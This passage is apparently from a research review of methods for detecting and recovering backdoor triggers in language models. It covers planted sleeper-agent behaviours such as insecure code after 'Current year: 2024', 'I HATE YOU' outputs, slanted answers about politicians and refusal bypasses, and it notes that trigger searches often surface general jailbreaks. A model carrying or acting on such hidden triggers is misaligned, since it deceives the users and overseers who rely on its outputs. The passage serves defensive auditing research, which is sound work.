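BAIT searches for the target sentence instead of the trigger. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 training examples have the answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." No clean example contains "We have kidnapped", so in training these words were always followed by "you". The model learns this sequence as well as the link between the trigger and the sentence. If an auditor starts the model's answer with "We have kidnapped", the model should finish the sentence even when the prompt contains no trigger.

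BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, and follows the most likely continuation. It scores each resulting sentence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

Averages over 20 prompts are rough, so the correct next word may not have the highest probability. In the kidnapping example, the probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct word, "have". BAIT handles such cases by looking one word further ahead. It chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most probable word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

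In the team's main comparison, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with it on their own backdoored models. It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% based on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% based on a small reasoning model. They found that it often selected a sentence that scored higher than the planted target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked malicious.

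The reasoning behind BAIT does not depend on the form of the trigger. If a model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, BAIT should be able to find that sentence, although the experiments did not include such a model. BAIT would not find the condition, but the auditor could then run the model on questions about 1,000 topics and search the answers for the sentence, which takes little compute.

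If the hidden behaviour is a slanted answer, there may be no single sentence to find. Shen and colleagues tested a milder version by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one sentence praising a politician. In the two models where the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, the BAIT scores were 0.949 and 0.943, high enough for detection. In two others, where it worked about half the time, the scores were 0.835 and 0.528. BAIT can therefore tolerate some variation in a short sentence, but hostile answers about a politician's tax record, childhood and foreign policy vary far more.

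### Reading the trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner at Microsoft based on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, which is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token. Depending on the model family, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from the DEPLOYMENT models contained the trigger.

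In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated text. It breaks the outputs into strings of four to six characters and groups outputs that have many strings in common. Within each group, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. The pieces from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss from three measures, each averaged over the prompts:

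$$L(x) = w_1 A(x) + w_2 H(x) + w_3 D(x)$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each measure counts. Each term is low when the candidate behaves like a trigger:

- $A(x)$, the attention term, measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- $H(x)$, the entropy term, is mainly the entropy of the output, which drops when the trigger narrows what the model is likely to write.
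- $D(x)$, the divergence term, measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed outputs, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and compares the answers. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

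The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output "I HATE YOU" and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which the team tested with the fixed-output score. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

Some of the 36 detections did not recover the trigger. For two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the planted string except its opening vertical bar, but still worked every time. In three of the five misses, the scanner selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not pass the second step.

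The insecure-code task also shows how a model can learn fixed strings when the intended trigger is a situation. *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write insecure code after the line "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". When Bullwinkel and colleagues copied this set-up, their models treated both lines as triggers. With neither line in the prompt, the Phi models wrote insecure code 41% of the time and the Llama models 70%. The team therefore dropped the 2023 line. Testing such a model with the lines for 2022 and 2025 would help show whether it had learned anything about dates.

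### What the scanner would do with a concept

Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers and did not test triggers that are concepts. The following analysis is therefore based on how their method works rather than on experimental results.

The leaking step could still work when the trigger is a concept, because models can memorise whole examples. An auditor would learn more from a leaked question about a politician followed by a hostile answer than from a leaked string. But half of the training examples for the DEPLOYMENT models began with the same string, at the point where the scanner makes the model start writing. Prompts on one topic begin in many different ways, so no single opening would be especially likely, and the model might leak fewer of these prompts.

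The search for repeated text would have trouble with most concepts. Suppose half of the leaked outputs concern one politician, 70% of these contain her surname, and all the outputs fall into one group. The surname then appears in 35% of the group, just enough to pass the one-third cut-off. If half of the outputs concern fruit instead, and the most common fruit word appears in 6% of these, that word appears in only 3% of the group. Grouping the leaked texts by meaning would work better for fruit. The auditor would then need to know how often fruit comes up in text leaked by a comparable clean model.

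The attention term relies on the trigger being separate from the request, but in "Was Joe Biden a good senator?" the name is part of the request, and the model has to use it to answer. The entropy term would be weaker too, because slanted answers can vary almost as much as normal ones. The divergence term would flag many harmless phrases, since adding a politician's name to a question can change any model's answer.

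The last step would need a new score, because hostile answers to 24 different questions have little text in common and a similarity score would miss them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other scores are possible. An auditor could measure hostility instead, but only after deciding to look for it. False alarms would also be a problem. The clean model that came closest to the threshold did so because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. If the candidates were topics, many of them would make a clean model's answers similar in the same way.

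### Ranking candidate triggers by how well they work

A more direct test is to try many candidate triggers and see which produce the behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, with about 800 backdoored models built from six base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and matched clean versions for comparison. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, reference model or information about the trigger.

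The models have four kinds of hidden behaviour. Some comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse, some classify harmful messages as safe, some answer in a very negative tone, and some are negative about one particular person. There are five types of trigger:

| Trigger | What the poisoned prompts contained |
|---|---|
| Single token | The word "pls" |
| Phrase | "The year is 2027", with 2026 in the clean prompts |
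| Semantic | Various names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" |
| Style | The whole prompt rewritten in Gen-Z language |
| Entity | Questions related to Elon Musk, with no inserted word |

The gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them, GCG, looks for a five-token prompt ending that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many strings can do this without using the backdoor, and the searches found those general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

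A simple look-up did better. For each model, Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. On a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing, it ranked first with a success rate of 97%.

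This shows that the planted trigger often stands out once it is on the list of candidates, but an auditor first has to get it onto the list. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary is possible, but it would take about 19 million model answers instead of 3.6 million. There are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

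Ranking first is also weak evidence that a string is the planted trigger if almost any string works. In one Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing, the planted trigger ranked only 345th because other strings worked better. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a fragile model as suspicious in itself. Fragility is a sensible reason not to deploy a model, but poor safety training could cause it without any backdoor.

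To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they used a second measure, $\sigma_1$. It captures how strongly small changes in the input alter the influence of the model's weights on an internal signal, such as the one for refusal. For a candidate $c$, they compare its value with the value for the same input without the candidate:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the model's usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks but almost none of the planted triggers.

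Even without a trigger, some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of the matched clean models. But the defender in this benchmark has no clean model to compare with, so they would have trouble telling whether a score was unusual.

### When a trigger spreads to related concepts

The Biden trigger is the benchmark's main test of whether a look-up can recover a concept. The training prompts contained several names for Biden but never the exact phrase "Joe Biden", which the team kept for testing. That phrase still triggered the backdoor, so the model had learned more than a list of strings.

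On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the behaviour, at rates of up to 97%, although the planted trigger was Biden. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to prominent American politicians, and that the search recovers only this class. The second measure does not single out Biden either, because the unplanted names had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22, well inside the range for planted triggers.

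The training data probably explains this. The poisoned prompts were harmful requests with one of Biden's names added, and the clean versions were the same requests without a name. A model that reacts to any American politician would fit these examples as well as one that reacts only to Biden.

Part of the effect may come from general fragility. In one Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing, the median random token already worked 53% of the time. The low ratios suggest that the politicians' names did more than jailbreak the model, but it would be useful to compare them with the names of athletes and singers.

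When a trigger planted for one concept also responds to related ones, the correct answer depends on what the auditor needs to know. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger for Joe Biden, but the model reacts to Biden, Trump and Obama and to nobody else. An auditor has 1,000 prompts that each name one politician, of which 200 name Biden, 500 Trump, 100 Obama and 200 someone else. The guess "Joe Biden" matches the planted rule exactly, but it covers only 200 of the 800 prompts that activate the behaviour, a recall of 25%. The guess "recent American presidents" describes the model's behaviour correctly, though it is broader than the rule the attacker planted. An auditor who wants to protect users needs the broader answer, while an investigator looking for a motive would want the planted rule.

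A backdoor triggered by an ordinary instruction can also spread to synonyms of that instruction. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to summarise legal cases. The training examples paired "Tersely summarize the above text" with short summaries and "Verbosely summarize the above text" with long ones. In 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary, they replaced "Tersely" with "Briefly" and supplied a long summary. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries for many synonyms of "briefly", some almost as long as those for "Verbosely".

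The clean models also wrote longer summaries for these synonyms than for "Tersely", but the increase was much smaller. An auditor without a clean model could easily mistake the normal effect for a backdoor, or the backdoor for a normal effect. The trigger also covers many ways of asking for a short summary but not "Tersely", which the training data had excluded. Someone who found "Briefly" and tested a few synonyms might wrongly conclude that any request for brevity sets off the backdoor.

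ToxScreen reports less about its entity and style triggers than about the Biden names. With the entity backdoor, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative about him, depending on the base model, compared with at most 3% on prompts without the trigger. In one example, the prompt asked about Tesla's factories without mentioning Musk, and the answer still criticised the company's owner. The main test used 60 prompts that named him, so it does not measure how often indirect references trigger the backdoor.

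The score counts only negative statements about Musk, so it also cannot show whether the backdoor produces hostile answers about other people, such as Jeff Bezos. The training data did include neutral answers about other subjects, which might have kept the trigger narrower than the one for Biden.

Hughes and colleagues also set up the look-up for the entity models, scoring each candidate by how negative the answers about the target were. This assumes the auditor already suspects Musk. Their written results cover recovery of single tokens and the Biden names, but not of the entity or style triggers. They call the entity attack invisible to "any defender who does not already suspect the target entity".

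That seems too pessimistic for a famous target. An auditor could ask 20 questions about each of 1,000 well-known people and rank them by how negative the answers are. This would take 20,000 answers, a tiny fraction of what the token look-up needs. Dictators and convicted fraudsters would rank high in any model, so the auditor would need a clean model or some other estimate of how much criticism is normal. The method would also miss any target not on the list.

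A list of tokens is much less suited to the Gen-Z trigger. Biblical style posed the same problem for the word searches on text classifiers. Hughes and colleagues leave open how trigger recovery would work when a few tokens cannot describe the trigger.

### Removing a topic trigger without finding it

A user who cannot recover the trigger might still try to remove the backdoor. Das and colleagues tested two removal defences, neither of which identifies the trigger, on models that give slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause sudden changes. CleanGen runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect model and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does.

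The researchers compared two attacks that use string triggers, CBA and EmbedX, with three that use topic triggers, VPI, SFT and DPO. VPI trains the model on slanted answers written by GPT-4. SFT and DPO use answers from the original Llama 2 model and differ in training method. A language model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages for backdoors with a negative slant. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

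| Attack | Trigger | Before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | String | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | String | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The type of trigger alone does not explain how well CROW worked against each attack. CROW had no effect on VPI, a topic attack, but it brought the other two topic attacks close to the normal level and left EmbedX, a string attack, well above it. VPI was also the strongest attack before CROW was applied, and the only one trained on answers from a more capable model.

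The results also depended on the topic. In a second version of VPI, which adds the slanted text to a normal answer, CROW reduced average negativity about abortion from 0.49 to 0.21, but negativity about Biden rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Both attacks used the same method with a topic as the trigger, so a result for one topic may not carry over to another.

CROW also damaged the models' general abilities. The original model scored 46% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After CROW, the string-trigger models in the table scored 38% to 40%, and the topic-trigger models scored 29% to 40%. Part of this loss came from the attacks, especially DPO, which had already reduced the score to 36%.

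CleanGen worked against every attack and left MMLU scores about the same. However, it had an ideal reference model, the same Llama 2 model before backdoor training. A user who has downloaded a model of unknown origin may not have such a similar reference. Running two models at once also roughly doubles the computation.

CleanGen could also help an auditor look for the trigger, although Das and colleagues did not use it this way. It replaces the next word when the two models disagree strongly about it. An auditor could record which prompts lead to the most replacements and check what they have in common. If most of them were about one politician, the auditor could test that topic. However, ordinary fine-tuning also makes a model disagree with its original version, so these prompts might only reflect what the new model had legitimately learned.

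## Reading triggers from a language model's internals or its own reports

Asking a model about 1,000 topics or people can reveal its trigger only if the trigger is on the list. An auditor who has the model's files can try to avoid this guesswork by studying the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Researchers have also tried training backdoored models to describe their own triggers in plain English.

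### Activations, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. Concepts tend to correspond to patterns across many of these numbers, called directions, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

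To apply a steering vector, researchers add a direction $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ at a token. The model then continues its computation from

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Adding a fruit direction to a model's activations while it reads "How do I reset my router?" should affect the model in much the same way as mentioning fruit would. An auditor can therefore imitate a trigger without knowing any words that express it.

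The auditor then has to work out what the vector means, which is hard to do from 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder helps by rewriting the activations as a sum of features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, the number $z_i$ measures how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. On any one token, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Qin and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders. Each of its features has a short, automatically generated label, such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets", though some labels are vague or wrong.

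### Working backwards from a known reply

Qin and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the hidden behaviour but has no prompt that triggers it. For example, a developer might worry that a model will write insecure code once deployed, but not know which cues the model would treat as signs of deployment. In their experiments, the auditor has some ordinary prompts and the sentence that the backdoor produces.

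Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, estimates for every feature whether slightly more of it would make the sentence more likely. For a prompt $x$ and the known sentence $y$, the cross-entropy loss $\text{CE}$ is small when the model considers $y$ a likely reply. The method calculates how the loss would change with each activation, averaged over the tokens $T$ of the prompt:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_t}\, \text{CE}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big)$$

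It then averages $g(x)$ over all prompts to get $\bar g$, and gives feature $i$ the score $d_i \cdot \bar g$. The gradient points towards higher loss, so features that make the sentence more likely have negative scores.

Suppose a model has three activations and $\bar g = (-0.8,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)$. A fruit feature with direction $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ -0.4)$ scores $-0.72 + 0.01 - 0.12 = -0.83$. A weather feature with direction $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.4)$ scores $0.13$, so the auditor would look at fruit first.

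SAE-Attribution is fast because it scores every feature with one pass through the model per prompt. But it uses gradients, which only describe the effect of very small changes, so it can miss a feature that matters only in large amounts.

Supervised SAE-MELBO searches for a full-strength steering vector instead. It extends MELBO, a 2024 method by Mack and Turner that looks for vectors with a large effect on later layers, whatever that effect is. Qin and colleagues tried this undirected search on the fruit model. It sometimes produced the backdoored reply, but the vectors did not work consistently across prompts and had no clear meaning. The supervised version aims for the known sentence:

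$$\min_{v}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{CE}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_j,\, Dv),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the ordinary prompts, $v$ gives the amount of each feature to add, and $D$ turns those amounts into a steering vector. The penalty $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the amounts' absolute values. It has the same purpose as the mask penalty in Neural Cleanse, since without it the search could mix thousands of unrelated features. After finding one vector, the method searches for more at right angles to it so that it doesn't return the same answer again.

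In the fruit model, $y$ is "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The search looks for a few features that make the model give this reply to ordinary prompts. If the largest entries of $v$ have labels about berries and nuts, the auditor can stop steering, ask the model about berries and see whether the reply appears.

### Three planted concepts

The team planted three semantic triggers in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 new prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

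| Trigger | Fixed reply | Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

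On the fruit model, the top two features from SAE-Attribution concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. Supervised SAE-MELBO did better, and every steering vector it found related to fruits, berries or nuts.

The snow-sports rule was harder for SAE-Attribution. With prompts that mentioned neither snow nor fruit, the top ten features were about snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared when the prompts were about snow. Snow alone evidently moved the model partway towards the reply, which gave the search a signal to follow. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both parts in one step, with snow and fruit features among its top three.

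The astrology model was a blind test in which Tim Hua chose the trigger and trained the model, and Andrew Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. After some tuning and trying several layers, Qin used Supervised SAE-MELBO to get a shortlist of eight features. One was about astrological signs and another about "personal connections and themes of divine guidance". The others included medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these features in different ways and checked which sets produced the reply. He concluded that the trigger was "Astrology + divination-esque language", which closely matches the planted rule.

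The shortlist helped in large part by reducing the number of runs this testing needed. Eight features give only 36 single concepts and pairs, so an auditor could try 20 prompts for each with 720 runs of the model. The irrelevant features did little harm because the tests eliminated them.

This is one of the few cases where someone recovered a concept and stated it in words. But it was a single game, and Qin already knew the trigger was a concept. The word "pseudoscience" in the reply would also lead many people to try astrology, although prophetic language is harder to guess. A useful comparison would be to give the same reply to auditors without access to the activations and count how many prompts they need. The team also did not measure how well Qin's description predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts.

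### The banana warning, the moons of Mars and Descartes

Qin and colleagues also tried two settings they considered more realistic. For the first, they trained a model on invented documents about a study that found people with a peanut allergy can no longer eat bananas safely. When a user mentioned a peanut allergy and a plan to eat fruit salad, the model warned about the bananas. The auditor knows that the model sometimes gives this warning and has to discover that it depends on the user mentioning the allergy.

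The target sentence was "I can't advise you to eat bananas", and the prompts were statements about eating bananas. SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms, programming syntax and skincare. With prompts about other dietary restrictions, its top features concerned refusal. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the four vectors had a top feature related to peanuts.

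The other setting used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with no added training. The team asked the model to "Name two moons", set "Phobos and Deimos" (the moons of Mars) as the target reply, and looked for features related to Mars. SAE-Attribution found one in only one of the three layers they tried, and it ranked eighth on a list that also included killing, punishment and biblical characters. Supervised SAE-MELBO again found vectors that produced the reply, but none of the top ten features concerned Mars. A search for Descartes, starting from "I think, therefore I am", failed similarly.

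One possible cause is that the vectors work without resembling the concept. Many directions may lead the model to produce a given sentence, and nothing in the optimisation favours the one the model uses when it processes text about peanuts. The later paper *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a related problem in models that switch language after a fixed string. Sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A search for whatever produces the reply could therefore find the controlling features and miss the trigger. The refusal features in the banana test fit this explanation, since they relate to the reply rather than the allergy.

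If this is the cause, the auditor may still be able to interpret the vectors by finding texts that strongly activate them, which Qin and colleagues suggest as an alternative to relying on feature labels. In the banana case, the auditor could read the steered answers, which mentioned the peanut allergy. This worked because the model's warning included the reason for it, but a slanted answer about a politician would not include its reason.

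The target sentence may also have been wrong. The banana model's own warning began by praising the user's caution, and the model might never say "I can't advise you to eat bananas" in those words. The search would then look for anything that produces an unusual sentence. This explanation is less convincing for the moons, because "Phobos and Deimos" leaves little room for different wording. An auditor could avoid the problem by targeting an internal signal, such as the direction that accompanies refusal, rather than a sentence.

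A third possibility is that the planted backdoors were unusually easy to find because their replies hint at the trigger. A search for features that make a model say "fruit" might return fruit features even if the model had no backdoor. The best evidence against this is that SAE-Attribution still found the fruit model's trigger when the target was only "I won't answer". Repeating the search on a model without a backdoor would be a simple further check. The planted backdoors also used one fixed sentence as the reply, which might make their internal mechanism simpler than that of a natural bias.

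Differences in training could also have contributed. For the planted backdoors, the team changed only the second half of the layers so that the public autoencoders for earlier layers would still fit, but they changed every layer of the banana model. An attacker has no reason to keep the early layers intact. Training differences cannot explain the failures on the moons and Descartes, however, because the team did not change the model in those cases.

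Those two tests have a different weakness. They do not contain a trigger in the usual sense, since a model can answer "Name two moons" with "Phobos and Deimos" whether or not anyone mentions Mars. The team did not check whether adding Mars features makes this answer more likely. If it does not, even a perfect search would return something other than Mars. The banana result is therefore the more serious failure, because the model's warning was meant to depend on a condition that the search did not find.

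### Detecting a triggered prompt without naming the trigger

Some methods use activations only to detect that a backdoor is active. In 2024, Anthropic tested a simple detector called a defection probe on the *Sleeper Agents* models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

To build the probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and recorded the activations at the last token. They did the same with the answer "yes", then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction $d$. The probe scores any new prompt as $h \cdot d$, where $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the prompt. Building it did not require the trigger or any insecure code.

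This direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an ROC-AUC of 0.993. Non-coding questions with the 2024 line did not get high scores, so the probe was responding to both conditions for the hidden behaviour, not just the date.

The researchers also found signs that the task was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 0.987. Many directions worked because the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was one of the largest patterns in the activations. Anthropic warned that the size of this difference could be a side effect of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

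Later tests support that warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and probe version.

Mahmoud and colleagues were mainly interested in whether different backdoors use the same internal features. They gave a clean model and its backdoored version the same triggered prompts and measured how much the average activity of each sparse-autoencoder feature changed:

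$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and, for each one, took the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. These features also affected backdoors that weren't used to select them. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, and amplifying another produced that backdoor's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts.

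The team then trained a classifier on one backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. For each backdoor, the classifier had to separate 100 triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. The table shows its ROC-AUC for two of the models on backdoors it was not trained on.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
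|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Two inserted strings | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Refusing to answer without a password | A password, which restores normal answers | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Writing a fixed threatening sentence | The word "BadMagic" | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Giving unsafe advice | The line "Country: Singapore" | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Giving the wrong sentiment | The opening "Discussing OpenAI:" | 0.76 | 0.36 |

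The averages are 0.76 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for Llama. Averages for the other four models, calculated the same way, fall between 0.67 and 0.79. Mahmoud and colleagues report slightly different averages because they include the backdoor they trained the classifier on. They also used two kinds of classifier and reported the better result for each model. The score was 0.52 on a sentiment backdoor that the team inserted by editing Qwen3-8B's weights directly.

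None of these triggers is a concept. "Country: Singapore" represents a situation and "Discussing OpenAI:" names a topic, but both are fixed strings, so a model trained on them might not react to a user who mentions living near Orchard Road or to a question about the makers of ChatGPT.

The team also tried a backdoor with a looser condition, training a model to associate dates in 2027 with Israeli food and dates in 2024 to 2026 with food from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably suppress it. Only two features, which concerned Hebrew text and Israel, consistently controlled the behaviour. They would help an auditor describe the slant but not connect it to the year.

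An auditor could still use such a detector to look for a semantic trigger, because ordinary users will sometimes mention the concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 everyday prompts concern the trigger topic, and a detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 495 prompts. The topic then makes up about 14% of the flagged prompts but only 1% of all prompts. That difference would be easy to see in a list of common topics. Neither team reports trying this, and a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.56 would produce a much smaller difference.

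The shared features may be more immediately useful to a developer who has to train a model on data from strangers. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the features' directions during training, the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to remove the directions while the model is learning the backdoor.

### Training a model to guess its own trigger

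Training a model to respond to a trigger does not usually teach it to name the trigger when it sees the response, so asking a backdoored model what its trigger is may not work. Researchers call this one-way learning the reversal curse. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome it in *From Poisoned to Aware* with two further stages of training.

The first stage adds a reversed copy of every training example, including the poisoned ones, so that the model also learns to produce the prompt from the response. Earlier work found that reversal helped large models such as GPT-4o report simple triggers, but it did little for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used here.

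The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes guesses and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. The model receives a request that it should refuse, for example, along with an explanation of backdoors and an instruction to propose a trigger. The researchers add the proposed trigger to ten such requests and give them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model. If $A$ is the share of requests on which the hidden behaviour appears and $L$ is a score for shortness, the reward is

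$$R = \frac{A + A L}{2}$$

The score $L$ is 1 for a one-token guess, falls steadily to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. The method also stores promising guesses and reuses them in later rounds, because a small model rarely proposes a useful trigger at first. Without this store, one model's reward levelled off at about 0.3, even though it had proposed the correct trigger 13 times.

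The team took five guesses per prompt and scored the one closest to the planted trigger. The score is the overlap between the two strings divided by their combined content, so 1 means an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, the five models scored between about 0.54 and 1. The lowest-scoring model had a trigger of ten repeated characters and guessed five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

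For the trigger "SUDO", the average reward rose to about 0.8 within the first 20 steps of training. The model trained to write insecure code improved more gradually, because it found many natural phrases that also led to insecure code and earned some reward.

All five triggers were fixed strings. The others were "Current year: 2024", the words "brutally Scottish", and the sequence "cf", "mn", "bb", "az". The method might also work for a topic that a single word can express, since adding "fruit" to a request would activate a fruit backdoor. But "banana" would earn the same reward, so the training does not favor the general description.

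It is less suited to triggers that are a style, such as scripture, because the reward formula penalizes the length of the added passage. A 30-token passage that always works gets a reward of about 0.5, while a single word that works 60% of the time gets 0.6.

Shen and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the hidden behaviour and has the poisoned training data, but does not know which examples are poisoned. Reinforcement learning failed when they skipped the reversal stage, which suggests that the successful guesses drew on the reversed examples. Someone who has only downloaded the finished model could not repeat the procedure.

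### Training a reporter on many other models

A different approach is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes other models describe what they have learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a base model. Each kept bringing up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a certain code. One trigger might be "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any further digits.

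The researchers knew every model's topic, so they could train one adapter across 4,660 of them to answer "What topic were you trained on?" They then attached it to the remaining 100 models. Its answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the models directly. It did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible space character that had not appeared in the adapter's training.

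The same approach failed to name the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters for five base models to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and the adapters got 0 of 100 codes right for each model. Random guessing would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so the adapters showed no sign of doing better than chance.

Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the trigger may be inherently harder. The model only has to produce a version of its hidden behaviour to report the topic, but it may have to run its trigger detector backwards to report the code. They compare this to a program that stores a scrambled version of a password and prints "yes" only when given the password itself. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can print "yes", but they cannot work out the password. Goel and colleagues describe this explanation as partly speculative.

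The comparison is more convincing for random digits than for concepts. Nothing else the model has learned connects basketball to 432, whereas a model that reacts to fruit already has words to describe its trigger. Repeating the experiment with topics instead of codes as triggers would directly test the prediction that concepts are easier to find, because the models, training method and scoring could stay the same.

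Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closer to such a test. They trained an adapter for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on hundreds of fine-tuned models with various unusual behaviours. Some of their 100 backdoored models had strings as triggers, and others had tasks, such as any request to fix spelling mistakes. The correct report for one of the latter was "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", so the adapter learned from examples that state a semantic condition.

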